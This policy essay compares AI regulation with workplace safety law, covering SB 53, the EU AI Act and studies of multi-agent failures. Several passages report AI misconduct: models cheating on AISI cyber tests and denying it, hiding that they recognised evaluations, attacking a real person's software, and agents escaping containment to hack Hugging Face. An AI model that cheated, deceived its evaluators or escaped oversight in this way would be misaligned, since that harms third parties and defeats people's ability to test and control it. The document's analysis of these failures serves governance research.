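Australia has been considering a version closer to the original. An independent review by Delia Rickard, a former consumer regulator, recommended a single overarching duty for online services, and the government committed to a "digital duty of care" in November 2024. A year later it was still consulting on the design. The plan would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. It would use broad categories of harm, which would stay relevant longer than a list of specific types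 of content.

The British experience suggests that a general duty is harder to defend when the hazard is speech, because many people object to a company removing lawful opinions in a way they don't object to removing a loose rail from a ship. Chatbots raise the same difficulty, but agents that set picking rates or break into computers mostly don't. A legislature could therefore impose a broad duty covering AI systems' actions and use narrower rules for their speech.

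### Firms that write their own tests

Under SB 53, a company that promises 200 hours of testing and carries out 150 breaks the law, while a competitor that promises 20 hours and completes them complies. The law therefore gives a cautious developer some reason to promise less. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

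Defenders of these laws can reply that publishing a framework exposes a weak one to criticism, and that courts may hold developers to a higher standard. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 American ruling on a tugboat without a working radio. The owner was liable even though few tugs carried radios, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. A court could similarly decide that the whole AI industry tests too little. Such a ruling would help after an accident with modest damages, but a catastrophe could cost more than any developer could pay.

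Work safety law handles this better. A warehouse operator also writes its own risk assessment, but a court can find that it should have done more than it promised. Lawmakers could likewise amend SB 53 to require developers to take all reasonably practicable precautions. New York's abandoned ban on unreasonable risk would have partly done this. The EU code is stricter than the American laws because it requires a developer to stop when the risk is too high, although the developer still proposes the limit.

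### Can regulators keep up?

An outside standard is useful only if somebody can apply it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers existing government institutions poorly equipped to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. Management-based rules leave the analysis to the firm, but a regulator that knows very little may not recognise a bad analysis. Coglianese and Crum warn that firms can simply "go through the motions". Kierans and colleagues cite research showing that serious safety problems persisted in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, despite formal compliance.

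Ball and Ramakrishnan propose concentrating on frontier developers. They count only five to ten in the United States, so a small expert agency could get to know each of them well. They also think the main purpose of early regulation is for officials to learn, through regular disclosures, what to worry about before they have to write detailed rules.

Another possibility is an industry body under government supervision. Cato points to FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers with the industry's expertise. A proposal in Lawfare would make membership compulsory for frontier developers and give the body's rules the force of law, with appeals to a government agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would capture the body. The proposal relies on the supervising agency and the body's governance to prevent that, so the government would still need some of its own experts.

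Outside auditors can provide expertise sooner, but the company being audited usually chooses and pays them, so an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce this problem by approving the auditors, assigning them to companies or reading their full reports.

### Developers below the threshold

A company with $400 million in revenue escapes SB 53's main duties even if its model is as dangerous as a larger rival's. A rich company also escapes them if it finds a way to build a dangerous model with less training. A spending threshold of $1 billion would also miss small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with a company that splits itself up to stay under the limit, as they already do in banking and labour law. They admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to many small developers.

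They reply that the largest developers will still create distinctive risks that need their own rules. This is a fair defence of regulating those developers first. A threshold spares start-ups the paperwork and lets a small agency concentrate on the models most likely to do something new.

Work safety law applies its general duty without a threshold of this kind. A café and a chemical plant owe the same duty, but only the plant needs a team of safety engineers to meet it. An AI law could likewise impose a short general duty on every developer and require published frameworks, audits and incident reports only from the few that exceed a threshold. A five-person company would have little to do under the general duty if it fine-tuned a model to write recipes, but a great deal if it trained one on dangerous viruses.

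### Workers and the public

The rules for AI developers include little of the worker consultation that workplace safety law requires. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so. But whistleblowers usually act alone and after something has gone wrong, without a safety representative's right to be consulted beforehand.

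Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The staff who gave those warnings might have had more influence if managers had been required to consult their elected representative. Australian representatives have the stronger power to stop dangerous work, but that power exists to protect workers and would need rewriting to protect the public.

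Most of the people at risk don't work for the developer. Warehouse pickers have no way to tell the developer that its latest model makes their work harder, and hundreds of millions of users can't elect a safety committee. Unions and consumer groups could represent some of these people if an AI law gave them a right similar to the one in Britain's Online Safety Act, which lets eligible bodies bring "super-complaints" to Ofcom about features that harm users.

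People also need to know what rules a developer is following. In September 2026 a coalition letter published by ARI (2026) urged President Trump to publish the confidential framework under which the government reviews frontier models. ARI had reported in August that the administration was regularly blocking model releases on unspecified criteria. It is reasonable to withhold a detailed account of how a model helped testers break into a network, since that could help criminals do the same, but it is much harder to justify withholding the standard that a model has to meet.

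## Hazards that appear only in use

Some hazards are already in an AI system before it is sold, and a good enough test would reveal them. The case for checking before sale is strongest if the serious hazards are of this kind. Other hazards don't exist until the system is used with particular people, tools and buildings, and these support a continuing duty. In 2026, researchers measured several that appear only when AI agents work alongside one another.

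### Accidents in which every part works

In December 1999 NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed, probably because its software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Investigators thought the most likely explanation was that the legs jolted a sensor as they unfolded, and the software treated the jolt as a landing. The legs, the sensor and the software all behaved as specified, but nobody had told the programmers to ignore the sensor's signals while the legs unfolded.

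Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses this loss to explain an engineering theory called system safety. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies the theory to AI. On this view, a system includes the hardware and software, the people who operate them, and the rules those people work under. Safety is a property of the whole system, so engineers can judge it only by examining how the parts behave together in their surroundings.

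Engineers can measure the reliability of a single part, but Dobbe argues that a reliable part is neither enough for safety nor always necessary for it. A very accurate facial recognition system can help a government persecute a minority. Weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots receive new measurements and train for sudden changes.

Improving one part of a system can make the whole more dangerous. The June version of the warehouse agent would have scored higher on a test of demand forecasting, but its better forecasts led to the larger deliveries that crowded the aisles.

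Dobbe also borrows Leveson's "curse of flexibility". Software has no physical limit like the strength of steel in a bridge, so developers keep adding functions and patches until nobody fully understands what the program should do. Dobbe considers large general-purpose models the extreme case and suggests that safety-critical work should often use something simpler. Dobbe thinks product standards under the AI Act can help but will never be enough, because they focus on technical measures.

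The claim that a model can't be safe in isolation is persuasive, but a model can still be dangerous in isolation. A model that readily explains how to make a nerve agent is dangerous in almost any organisation, and testing the model alone can reveal this. The theory is most useful for hazards like the one in the warehouse, which depend on the building as well as the software.

### Teams that behave worse than their members

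An experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows how little a test of individual agents may reveal. Groups of nine agents had to share resources to complete eight jobs. In some groups, every agent's prompt contained the same number, while in others each agent's prompt contained a different one. Groups running on a model called Sol completed an average of 5.12 jobs with the same number and 7.25 with different numbers.

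Both conditions used the same set of prompts and differed only in which agents were grouped together. The agents' individual choices were also nearly the same overall, with 160 of 216 asking for option A in one condition and 158 in the other. Someone who tested the agents one at a time would have found almost nothing to explain why the groups in one condition did so much better.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied a more serious failure. The researchers asked a single agent, and then a team of one manager and eight coders running on the same model, to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed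 case was fatal.

No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between saving patients and saving money. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of $1,445 or more. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so it missed about 16 more of the 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and five points or less for the two least capable models.

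The researchers attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others in the group. Team members were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix the harm they noticed. In a statistical analysis, those three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. Each coder kept to its own module, as instructed, which is what developers usually want agents to do.

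Giving the agents a group chat or having them review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. Work safety law similarly requires directors to check that somebody has the resources and authority to control hazards.

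These results come only from Claude models, on tasks designed to force a difficult choice, and they vary a lot from task to task. When the teams built a news recommender instead, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and diffusion of responsibility explained the gaps less clearly. So a supplier can't assume that a model that works well in a team on one task will do so on another.

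In those experiments, one organisation could design the whole team. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that serve different people but share something, such as a calendar or a budget. It compares two arrangements, one agent per user and a single coordinator for everyone, in 77 scenarios with up to five models.

In one set of scenarios, four to 16 researchers shared a limited computing budget. A coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result, while a team running on the same model achieved 30%. Larger teams often did less. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of agents that took any action fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of 16.

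In another set, agents tried to book urgent patients into a full clinic and rebook anyone they displaced. When each patient gave all the important information in one call, teams on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 92.8% of the time, close to the coordinator's 96.8%. When the same kind of information arrived over several calls, the teams' success rate fell to 56.9%, while the coordinator's fell only to 92.6%. A test with only complete calls would have missed nearly all of the problem.

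The remedies depended heavily on the setting. In group food orders and travel bookings, one agent often completed the purchase before reading another's message. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages made 73% of Opus 5's failed attempts succeed, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them unchanged. In the clinic, instructions such as "book before ending the call" helped the teams outperform the coordinator.

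Both studies used simulations, so testing can reveal at least some of these failures before release. But the researchers knew which agents would meet and what they would share, whereas the warehouse agent's supplier may not know that a customer's cleaning contractor uses another agent to book the same aisles.

### What tests before release can find

Some dangerous behaviour shows up well before a customer buys the product. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. In one evaluation that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing infrastructure. AISI treats its figures for cheating as lower bounds because its monitor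 may miss some cases.

A developer's own assessment can also cover much that a warehouse manager could not assess. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has chapters on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, including tests by outside organisations, and considers whether the model deliberately underperforms.

The harder problem is knowing how far a test result applies outside the test. Engineers understand the physics of crashes well enough to infer that a car that protects its passengers at 100 km/h should also protect them at 60. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody understands AI models well enough to draw similar conclusions about them.

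In one study, researchers gave 11 models 160 dangerous requests, such as how to smuggle drugs, and wrote each request in 20 ways that differed only in details such as punctuation, capital letters and the surrounding instructions. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5% depending on the wording, and for one it varied by 20%. The models were fairly small and are now old, so today's best models may be more consistent. Even so, a supplier that tests only one wording has weak grounds for assuming that its model will respond the same way to its customers' wording.

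### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help people oversee AI are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

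A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) discusses a more worrying figure from Anthropic. Investigators who examined the model's internal workings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, it is hard to know how much to trust a good result.

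Evaluators can't rely on a model's output to show whether it has recognized a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. For this reason, Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, wants outside testers to have access to models' internal workings.

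The opposite mistake can be just as dangerous. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software maintained by a real person who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it acknowledged that attacking would harm real people.

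Anthropic had four incidents in tests built by one evaluation partner. The partner told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. In such a case, the hazard includes both the model's false belief about its surroundings and the person who configured the network.

AISI responded to its incident by changing how it works. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. It had resumed most of its evaluation work by October.

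In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, draws a sensible conclusion from an earlier model. It considers tests before release necessary but would put more weight on releasing systems in stages, watching them in use, handling incidents and requiring developers to renew their authorisation. A product law could include all of these, but it would then be much more like a continuing duty.

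### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated computing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The models involved had not yet gone on sale. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents running on experimental versions of OpenAI's models took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. The complaint adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

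Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the finished model could not have caught this, because the attack happened much earlier in development. The danger also depended on factors outside the model, such as whether OpenAI's monitors covered the work. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same access as a developer's employees. It is trying to become such an evaluator, so it has a stake in the proposal, but its point about timing is correct.

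Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The complaint relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which lets officials act against conduct that endangers the community. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models while experimenting with them, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public about how carefully it tested. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

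Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from practices he considers risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also said it had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true or whether they amount to a breach of either law.

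The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which is more plausible for the general risk than for the details. OpenAI might not have predicted that hundreds of agents would cooperate against this particular company. But it knew that it was testing models with strong hacking abilities, and a model with those abilities may escape the computer that is supposed to contain it.

### When does each law begin to apply?

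Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on an AI system or model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside an isolated environment. A regulator could try to argue that OpenAI became subject to stricter rules when its precautions failed, though it would be odd if that failure alone changed which rules applied.

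Using a system internally is different from testing it. The Act defines "putting into service" to include a company's own use of a system in the EU for its intended purpose. If the warehouse company built its own agent and started using it, the Act's high-risk rules could apply from December 2027 even if the company never sold it.

The rules for general-purpose models can also apply during development. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from its "development", sale or use. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, later versions built on the same large training run count as part of the same model. The Act might therefore cover testing of the experimental versions if they came from a model that OpenAI already sold in the EU. If they came from a new training run, OpenAI would probably have had few enforceable duties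 for that model before releasing it.

This gives a developer fewer duties for a powerful model that it keeps to itself than for a weaker one that it sells. The gap may matter a great deal, because the complaint alleges that OpenAI is developing models drastically more advanced than anything on the market. Product liability would not close the gap. Under the EU's new directive, a company is not liable if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, and a business such as Hugging Face can't claim for its own losses in any case.

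A process duty would begin much earlier. Section 3 of Britain's 1974 Act covers how an employer conducts its undertaking, and testing models is part of an AI developer's business, just as repairing tanks was part of Octel's. No one would have to decide whether the model was a product, whether OpenAI had released it, or which training run it came from.

But the British duty protects people's health and safety, and breaking into a company's servers doesn't necessarily threaten either. If the agents had shut down a hospital's computers, the case for applying the duty would be much stronger. Work safety law therefore applies at the right time but covers too few kinds of harm. California's SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their models, but it mainly addresses catastrophes. A general duty on AI developers would have to protect other people's computer systems as well as their health and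 safety.

Public nuisance law has given California a rough substitute. It covers how people conduct an activity, and a court can order them to change what they do. Courts have disagreed about using it against companies that sell harmful products. In 2017 a California appeals court allowed a nuisance claim over the promotion of lead paint, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to hold Johnson & Johnson liable in nuisance for how it marketed opioids. The OpenAI case avoids part of that dispute because it is about running dangerous tests rather than selling anything. But the judge will have to apply a very old and general law to a new activity, and OpenAI will learn only years afterwards what it should have done.

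### Changes after release

Defenders of the product approach have a stronger case on systems that change after they are sold. If a high-risk system continues to learn, Article 43 of the AI Act lets the provider describe planned changes in the original assessment and technical documents. Those changes don't count as substantial modifications, so they need no new assessment.

The United States has a similar procedure for medical devices. Since December 2022, manufacturers have been able to ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. For AI, the agency recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make changes that follow the plan without returning to the agency for each one.

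For the warehouse agent, such a plan might allow monthly updates if each one passes a simulation with fast crews. The June version would probably have failed that test, and no manager would have needed to understand the software. The plan would work better than treating every update as a new product, which would delay repairs as well as dangerous changes.

A plan can cover only the changes its writer thinks of, and many changes that matter happen outside the product. If a customer narrows its aisles or gives the agent access to another supplier's software, the agent's code stays the same. The supplier could set conditions for such uses in its instructions, but would have to rely on the customer to notice any breach.

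The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires manufacturers to assess the hazards they can foresee from the ways a machine's behaviour is intended to evolve. Such a machine's control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. An outside body will have to assess some safety components that use machine learning.

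The limit on movement protects people even if the manufacturer fails to predict what the machine will learn. A robot arm that can't reach the aisle won't hit anyone there, whatever its software does. An equivalent rule is harder to write for the warehouse agent, which has no arm and injures people by changing the pace of their work. The closest would be a maximum picking rate.

Monitoring after the sale gives product law another advantage, because a supplier can combine evidence from many customers. Suppose the June update doubles injuries in 50 similar warehouses that normally record two a month each. Their combined weekly total would rise from about 23 injuries to about 46. The probability of such a rise occurring by chance is less than one in 10,000. The supplier could therefore have recognised the danger within the first week or two, long before any single manager could.

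This works only if customers send their injury records and the hazard is common. If the update causes two extra injuries a month in just one of 400 warehouses, they won't be noticeable in a total of about 800, which typically varies by about 28 from month to month by chance. That warehouse's manager is much more likely to notice them, especially if the pickers complain about the afternoon deliveries.

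Under the AI Act, a provider's monitoring of a high-risk system must include interactions with other AI systems where relevant, and customers must tell the provider about risks they notice. But the Act requires incident reports only for grave events such as death or serious harm to health, and a strained back may not qualify. A provider that wanted to detect such injuries would have to ask for more than the reports the law requires.

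### A hazard that nobody could have known about

A process duty doesn't make an employer liable for every unexpected hazard. Australian law requires a business to do what is reasonably practicable, which depends partly on what it knows, or ought reasonably to know, about a hazard and the ways to control it. British courts also consider foreseeability. A company may therefore have broken no law when a truly new hazard injures the first few people, though they can usually claim workers' compensation.

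Product liability has much the same gap wherever a state keeps the development risk defence. Neither approach can require a company to act on knowledge that doesn't exist. They differ more once evidence of harm appears. The warehouse company had a duty to investigate as the evidence accumulated, so it might have had a good excuse for the first injury in June, a weaker one in July and almost none by the end of August.

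New research can also change what a business ought to know. Srinivasan and colleagues published their findings in November 2026, so a large company that now sets up a team of agents without making anyone responsible for safety will find it harder to claim that the danger was unknown. A court would be less likely to expect the manager of a single warehouse to have read the paper, but the supplier should know about it and could pass on the advice in a page of instructions.

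The best protection against an unknown hazard is often to limit what can go wrong, as SeaWorld did with its barriers. AISI (2026) similarly concluded after its own incident that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. A process duty can require such a limit before anyone has worked out what the AI system might do, as long as the general danger is apparent and the cost isn't grossly disproportionate.

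Limits can also fail, so somebody has to keep checking that they still work. OpenAI mistakenly believed that its agents were in an isolated environment, and Anthropic's partner mistakenly believed that Claude had no internet access. In the warehouse, a supervisor could spend about five minutes on the morning after each update, before the pickers arrive, trying to set the picking rate above its maximum.

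## Who controls the risk and who must answer for it

The supplier of the warehouse agent controls the model, and the warehouse company controls the aisles. When a picker gets hurt, each can fairly say that the other controlled part of the risk.

Engineers have the same problem. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, distinguish "upstream" work on what a general model can do from "downstream" work on a system in its actual setting. In a care home, a humanoid robot needs a limit on the force it uses with frail people. In a factory, the same robot mainly endangers maintenance staff, who need to be able to disable it before they start work. Engineers can try to assess a component without knowing where it will be used, but they must then consider every possible use. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric car motor, which a carmaker might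 fit to each wheel or only to the rear axle, and a general-purpose AI model has many more uses.

### What the AI Act requires of deployers

The AI Act gives the provider most of the technical work and gives the deployer, here the warehouse company, a shorter list of duties. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, on a European Commission website, a deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and make sure any input data it controls is relevant and representative.

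The company's most demanding duty applies if it has reason to think that the agent may be dangerous even when used as instructed. It must then promptly tell the supplier and the market surveillance authority, and suspend use of the agent. By the end of July the warehouse had recorded eight injuries in two months, compared with the normal four. Chance alone would produce eight or more about one time in 20, so the company would have had good reason to suspect the update.

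A company can follow the AI system's manual, train a supervisor and keep perfect logs while pallets block its aisles. Article 26 of the EU AI Act covers the AI system and leaves the company's other legal duties in place, so work safety law must still deal with the pallets. Article 26 also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system, but not to consult them. The EU's 1989 work safety directive requires employers to consult workers when they plan and introduce new technology.

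### When a deployer becomes the provider

A deployer can take on the provider's much heavier duties, as the warehouse company would if it told a general-purpose assistant to allocate shifts. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this also happens if a deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system, so the Act makes one company at a time responsible for the system's design. A regulator can tell which company must answer for the design, but that company may have only changed the product without fully understanding it.

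*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) shows how hard it can be to tell when responsibility has moved. The paper is part of a series that had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in the answer. Schnurr imagines a retailer that buys software to rank job applicants. If the retailer starts using it to choose staff for promotion and adds a tool that analyses videos of candidates, it has probably made a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only adjusts the scoring weights on a settings screen that the vendor provides, which could change the risk without altering any code.

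Who counts as the provider after a change depends largely on whether the vendor foresaw that change in its original assessment. Schnurr points out that vendors can choose how broadly to write the assessment, and so influence who has to repeat it later. The warehouse company asked its agent to favour fast pickers. If the vendor had offered and assessed that setting, the vendor would remain the provider. If the company had achieved the same result by connecting the agent to its own tool, the vendor could argue that the company had become the provider.

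Risk can rise even when nobody has made a substantial modification. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk from surgery, and a planned update from its vendor makes it more accurate for elderly people. Another system, which nobody has changed, uses those estimates to decide how closely to watch patients after surgery, and it may now miss some who are deteriorating. Each vendor may have done what the Act requires for its own product. The hospital is in the best position to notice the problem because it connected the systems.

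Schnurr also considers Article 25 poorly suited to agents that take on high-risk work by themselves. Suppose a manager asks a general AI office assistant to find cover for next week, and it chooses people based on their performance reviews. The assistant is allocating work, but neither its developer nor the manager decided to give it that purpose.

### Duties that several parties share

Under section 16 of Australia's model work safety Act, several parties can owe the same duty at once, and each must meet the full standard even if the others also owe it. How much each must do depends on its capacity to influence and control the matter. A party can't reduce its duty by agreeing in a contract to give up that capacity. If the warehouse company gave up its right to halt the agent in return for a cheaper subscription, a court could still treat it as having that right.

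Section 46 requires parties with duties over the same matter to consult, cooperate and coordinate with one another, so far as is reasonably practicable. Before the June update, the warehouse company should have talked to the employment agency that provides some of its pickers. The agency might know that many of these pickers are new, and the company knows when the trolleys will be in the aisles. If the supplier also owes a duty over the pace of work, it should take part in those talks.

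The parties might each leave the problem to someone else, as the coding agents did in the experiments on teams. The law reduces this danger because a prosecutor can charge any of the parties, and one party's failure doesn't excuse another's. But a supplier with 400 customers may "consult" them all with a single email, and the law can't make a small customer's reply as influential as a large one's.

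### Duties on those who supply work equipment

British and Australian work safety laws also place duties on the businesses that make and supply things for use at work. Section 6 of Britain's 1974 Act requires anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an "article for use at work" to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that it will be safe when people at work set, use, clean or maintain it. They must arrange any necessary testing, provide adequate information about safe use, and revise that information if they learn of a serious risk. Designers and manufacturers must also carry out any research needed to discover and reduce risks.

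Section 6 limits these duties to matters within the party's control and excludes dangers that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. A customer can take on part of the responsibility by promising in writing to take specified safety steps. For example, a supplier might sell a machine without a guard because the buyer has agreed to fit one.

Sections 22 to 25 of the Australian model Act cover designers, manufacturers, importers and suppliers of "plant", substances and structures for workplaces, and section 26 covers those who install, construct or commission plant or structures. Designers must do the necessary calculations and tests and pass on the results. They must also make reasonable efforts to give current safety information to a business that uses the plant and asks for it. If the agent counts as plant, a warehouse manager could rely on that duty to ask what the June update would change.

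### Does software count?

In written question HL8200, a member of the House of Lords asked the British government whether section 6 applies to three kinds of AI software: software that controls physical things in a workplace, software that designs articles for use there, and software that supports human decisions affecting people's health and safety. In its answer, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, the government said that section 6 applies to AI and machine learning software. It added that the section prescribes no particular tests, so the designer, manufacturer, importer or supplier must develop tests good enough to show that the product is safe.

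That answer is helpful, but it doesn't bind a court and includes no reasoning from the Act's definitions. Section 53 defines an article for use at work as plant designed for people at work to use or operate, or a component of such plant. Plant "includes any machinery, equipment or appliance". Software that steers a robot arm is fairly easy to describe as a component of the arm, but an agent that sets shifts from a remote server is harder to fit within the definition. "Equipment" might cover it, since a business uses it to do a job, but the supplier could reply that Parliament meant physical things when it passed the Act in 1974.

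The Australian definition is a little more promising because it includes tools, components, and anything "fitted or connected" to machinery or equipment. The warehouse agent sends its picking rate to the scanners that pickers carry, so a prosecutor could argue that the agent is connected to them. Safe Work Australia also tells designers of AI that they have safety duties, but neither its guidance nor the definition settles whether software that only writes a roster is covered.

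New South Wales could have removed this doubt in 2026, but its new Act added no duty for AI developers, so their position there still depends on the meaning of "plant". A developer facing prosecution would probably argue that parliament's separate term, "digital work system", shows that such systems are not plant. The argument is not very strong, because the same thing can fall under two definitions.

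The warehouse company has to manage the risks from an agent without any new right to information from the company that made it. A national retailer can insist on advance notice of updates in its contract, but a business with 150 pickers may have to accept the supplier's standard terms. The smaller business can still cap the rate at its own site, test an update on one shift or stop using the agent.

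### What happens if the law regulates only one end?

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use game theory to model this problem with a regulator, a developer that creates a general-purpose technology, and a specialist that adapts it for a particular market. In the warehouse example, the specialist most resembles the agent's supplier, which builds on another company's model.

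The regulator moves first and sets a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both. The two companies then agree how to share their revenue. Next, the developer pays to bring the technology up to a safety level, *g*. The specialist sees this level and pays to raise it to a final level, *s*. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to final safety, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. If the companies split the revenue equally and every other constant is one, their profits are:

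**Developer: s/2 − g²**

**Specialist: s/2 − (s − g)²**

Without regulation, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives, because beyond that point extra safety costs it more than it earns. The developer also adds 0.25 for the same reason, so the final safety level is 0.5.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, which is below the product's current level. The developer stops paying for safety because the specialist will have to reach 0.49 anyway, and final safety falls to 0.49. The specialist does all the safety work and earns almost nothing, though that is still slightly better for it than not taking part.

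The formulas give the following results for different rules:

| Minimum safety levels | Developer's safety level (g) | Final safety (s) | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist only: 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Developer only: 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Developer 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

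Safety falls only slightly here, from 0.5 to 0.49, but it can fall further. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe. A minimum of 0.38 reduces safety by almost a quarter.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the game, some weak rule aimed only at the specialist will backfire however the companies share the revenue, as long as each gets some. They also prove that suitable minimums for both companies can raise safety and both companies' profits at once. Each company would gain if both invested more, but the specialist moves last and would be tempted to cut back. A legal minimum lets the developer rely on the specialist to invest.

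This is a good argument against putting a weak duty on the business nearest the user and none on the developer. The AI Act comes close to doing this where it lets a developer escape its duty to help by specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The argument is weaker against process duties in general, because a requirement to do everything reasonably practicable may demand much more than a low fixed minimum, and in the model, regulation does not backfire when the specialist's minimum is at or above the unregulated level.

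In the model, safety is also a single quantity that either company can supply and that brings in revenue. But the developer can't widen an aisle, however much it spends, and the pickers, who would benefit most from a safer agent, aren't the ones buying it.

### The robot at Volkswagen

In June 2015 a robot killed a young technician at Volkswagen's factory in Baunatal, Germany. The Local's *Assembly robot crushes worker at Volkswagen* (2015) reports that he was helping to set up the robot for a new production line when the robot started, grabbed him and pressed him against a metal slab. The AI Incident Database found no AI in the robot, so the case is useful only as an example of divided control.

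The technician worked for an outside firm. According to IPESearch's *Robot kills worker at Volkswagen, Germany* (2015), that firm owned the robot and had not yet handed it over to Volkswagen. The technician was in the production area with the robot while others stood outside. Volkswagen controlled the factory, his employer controlled the installation, and whoever designed the robot had determined how it could start.

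Volkswagen initially attributed the worker's death to human error rather than a problem with the robot. Fox Business' *Robot grabs worker, causing fatal injuries at Volkswagen plant in Germany* adds that prosecutors were considering whether to bring charges and, if so, against whom. Gesmann-Nuissl and Meyer, in *Smart but Safe*, blame a configuration error. *A Robot May Not Injure a Worker*, from the US public health agency CDC, considered it unclear whether the error was human or in the engineering.

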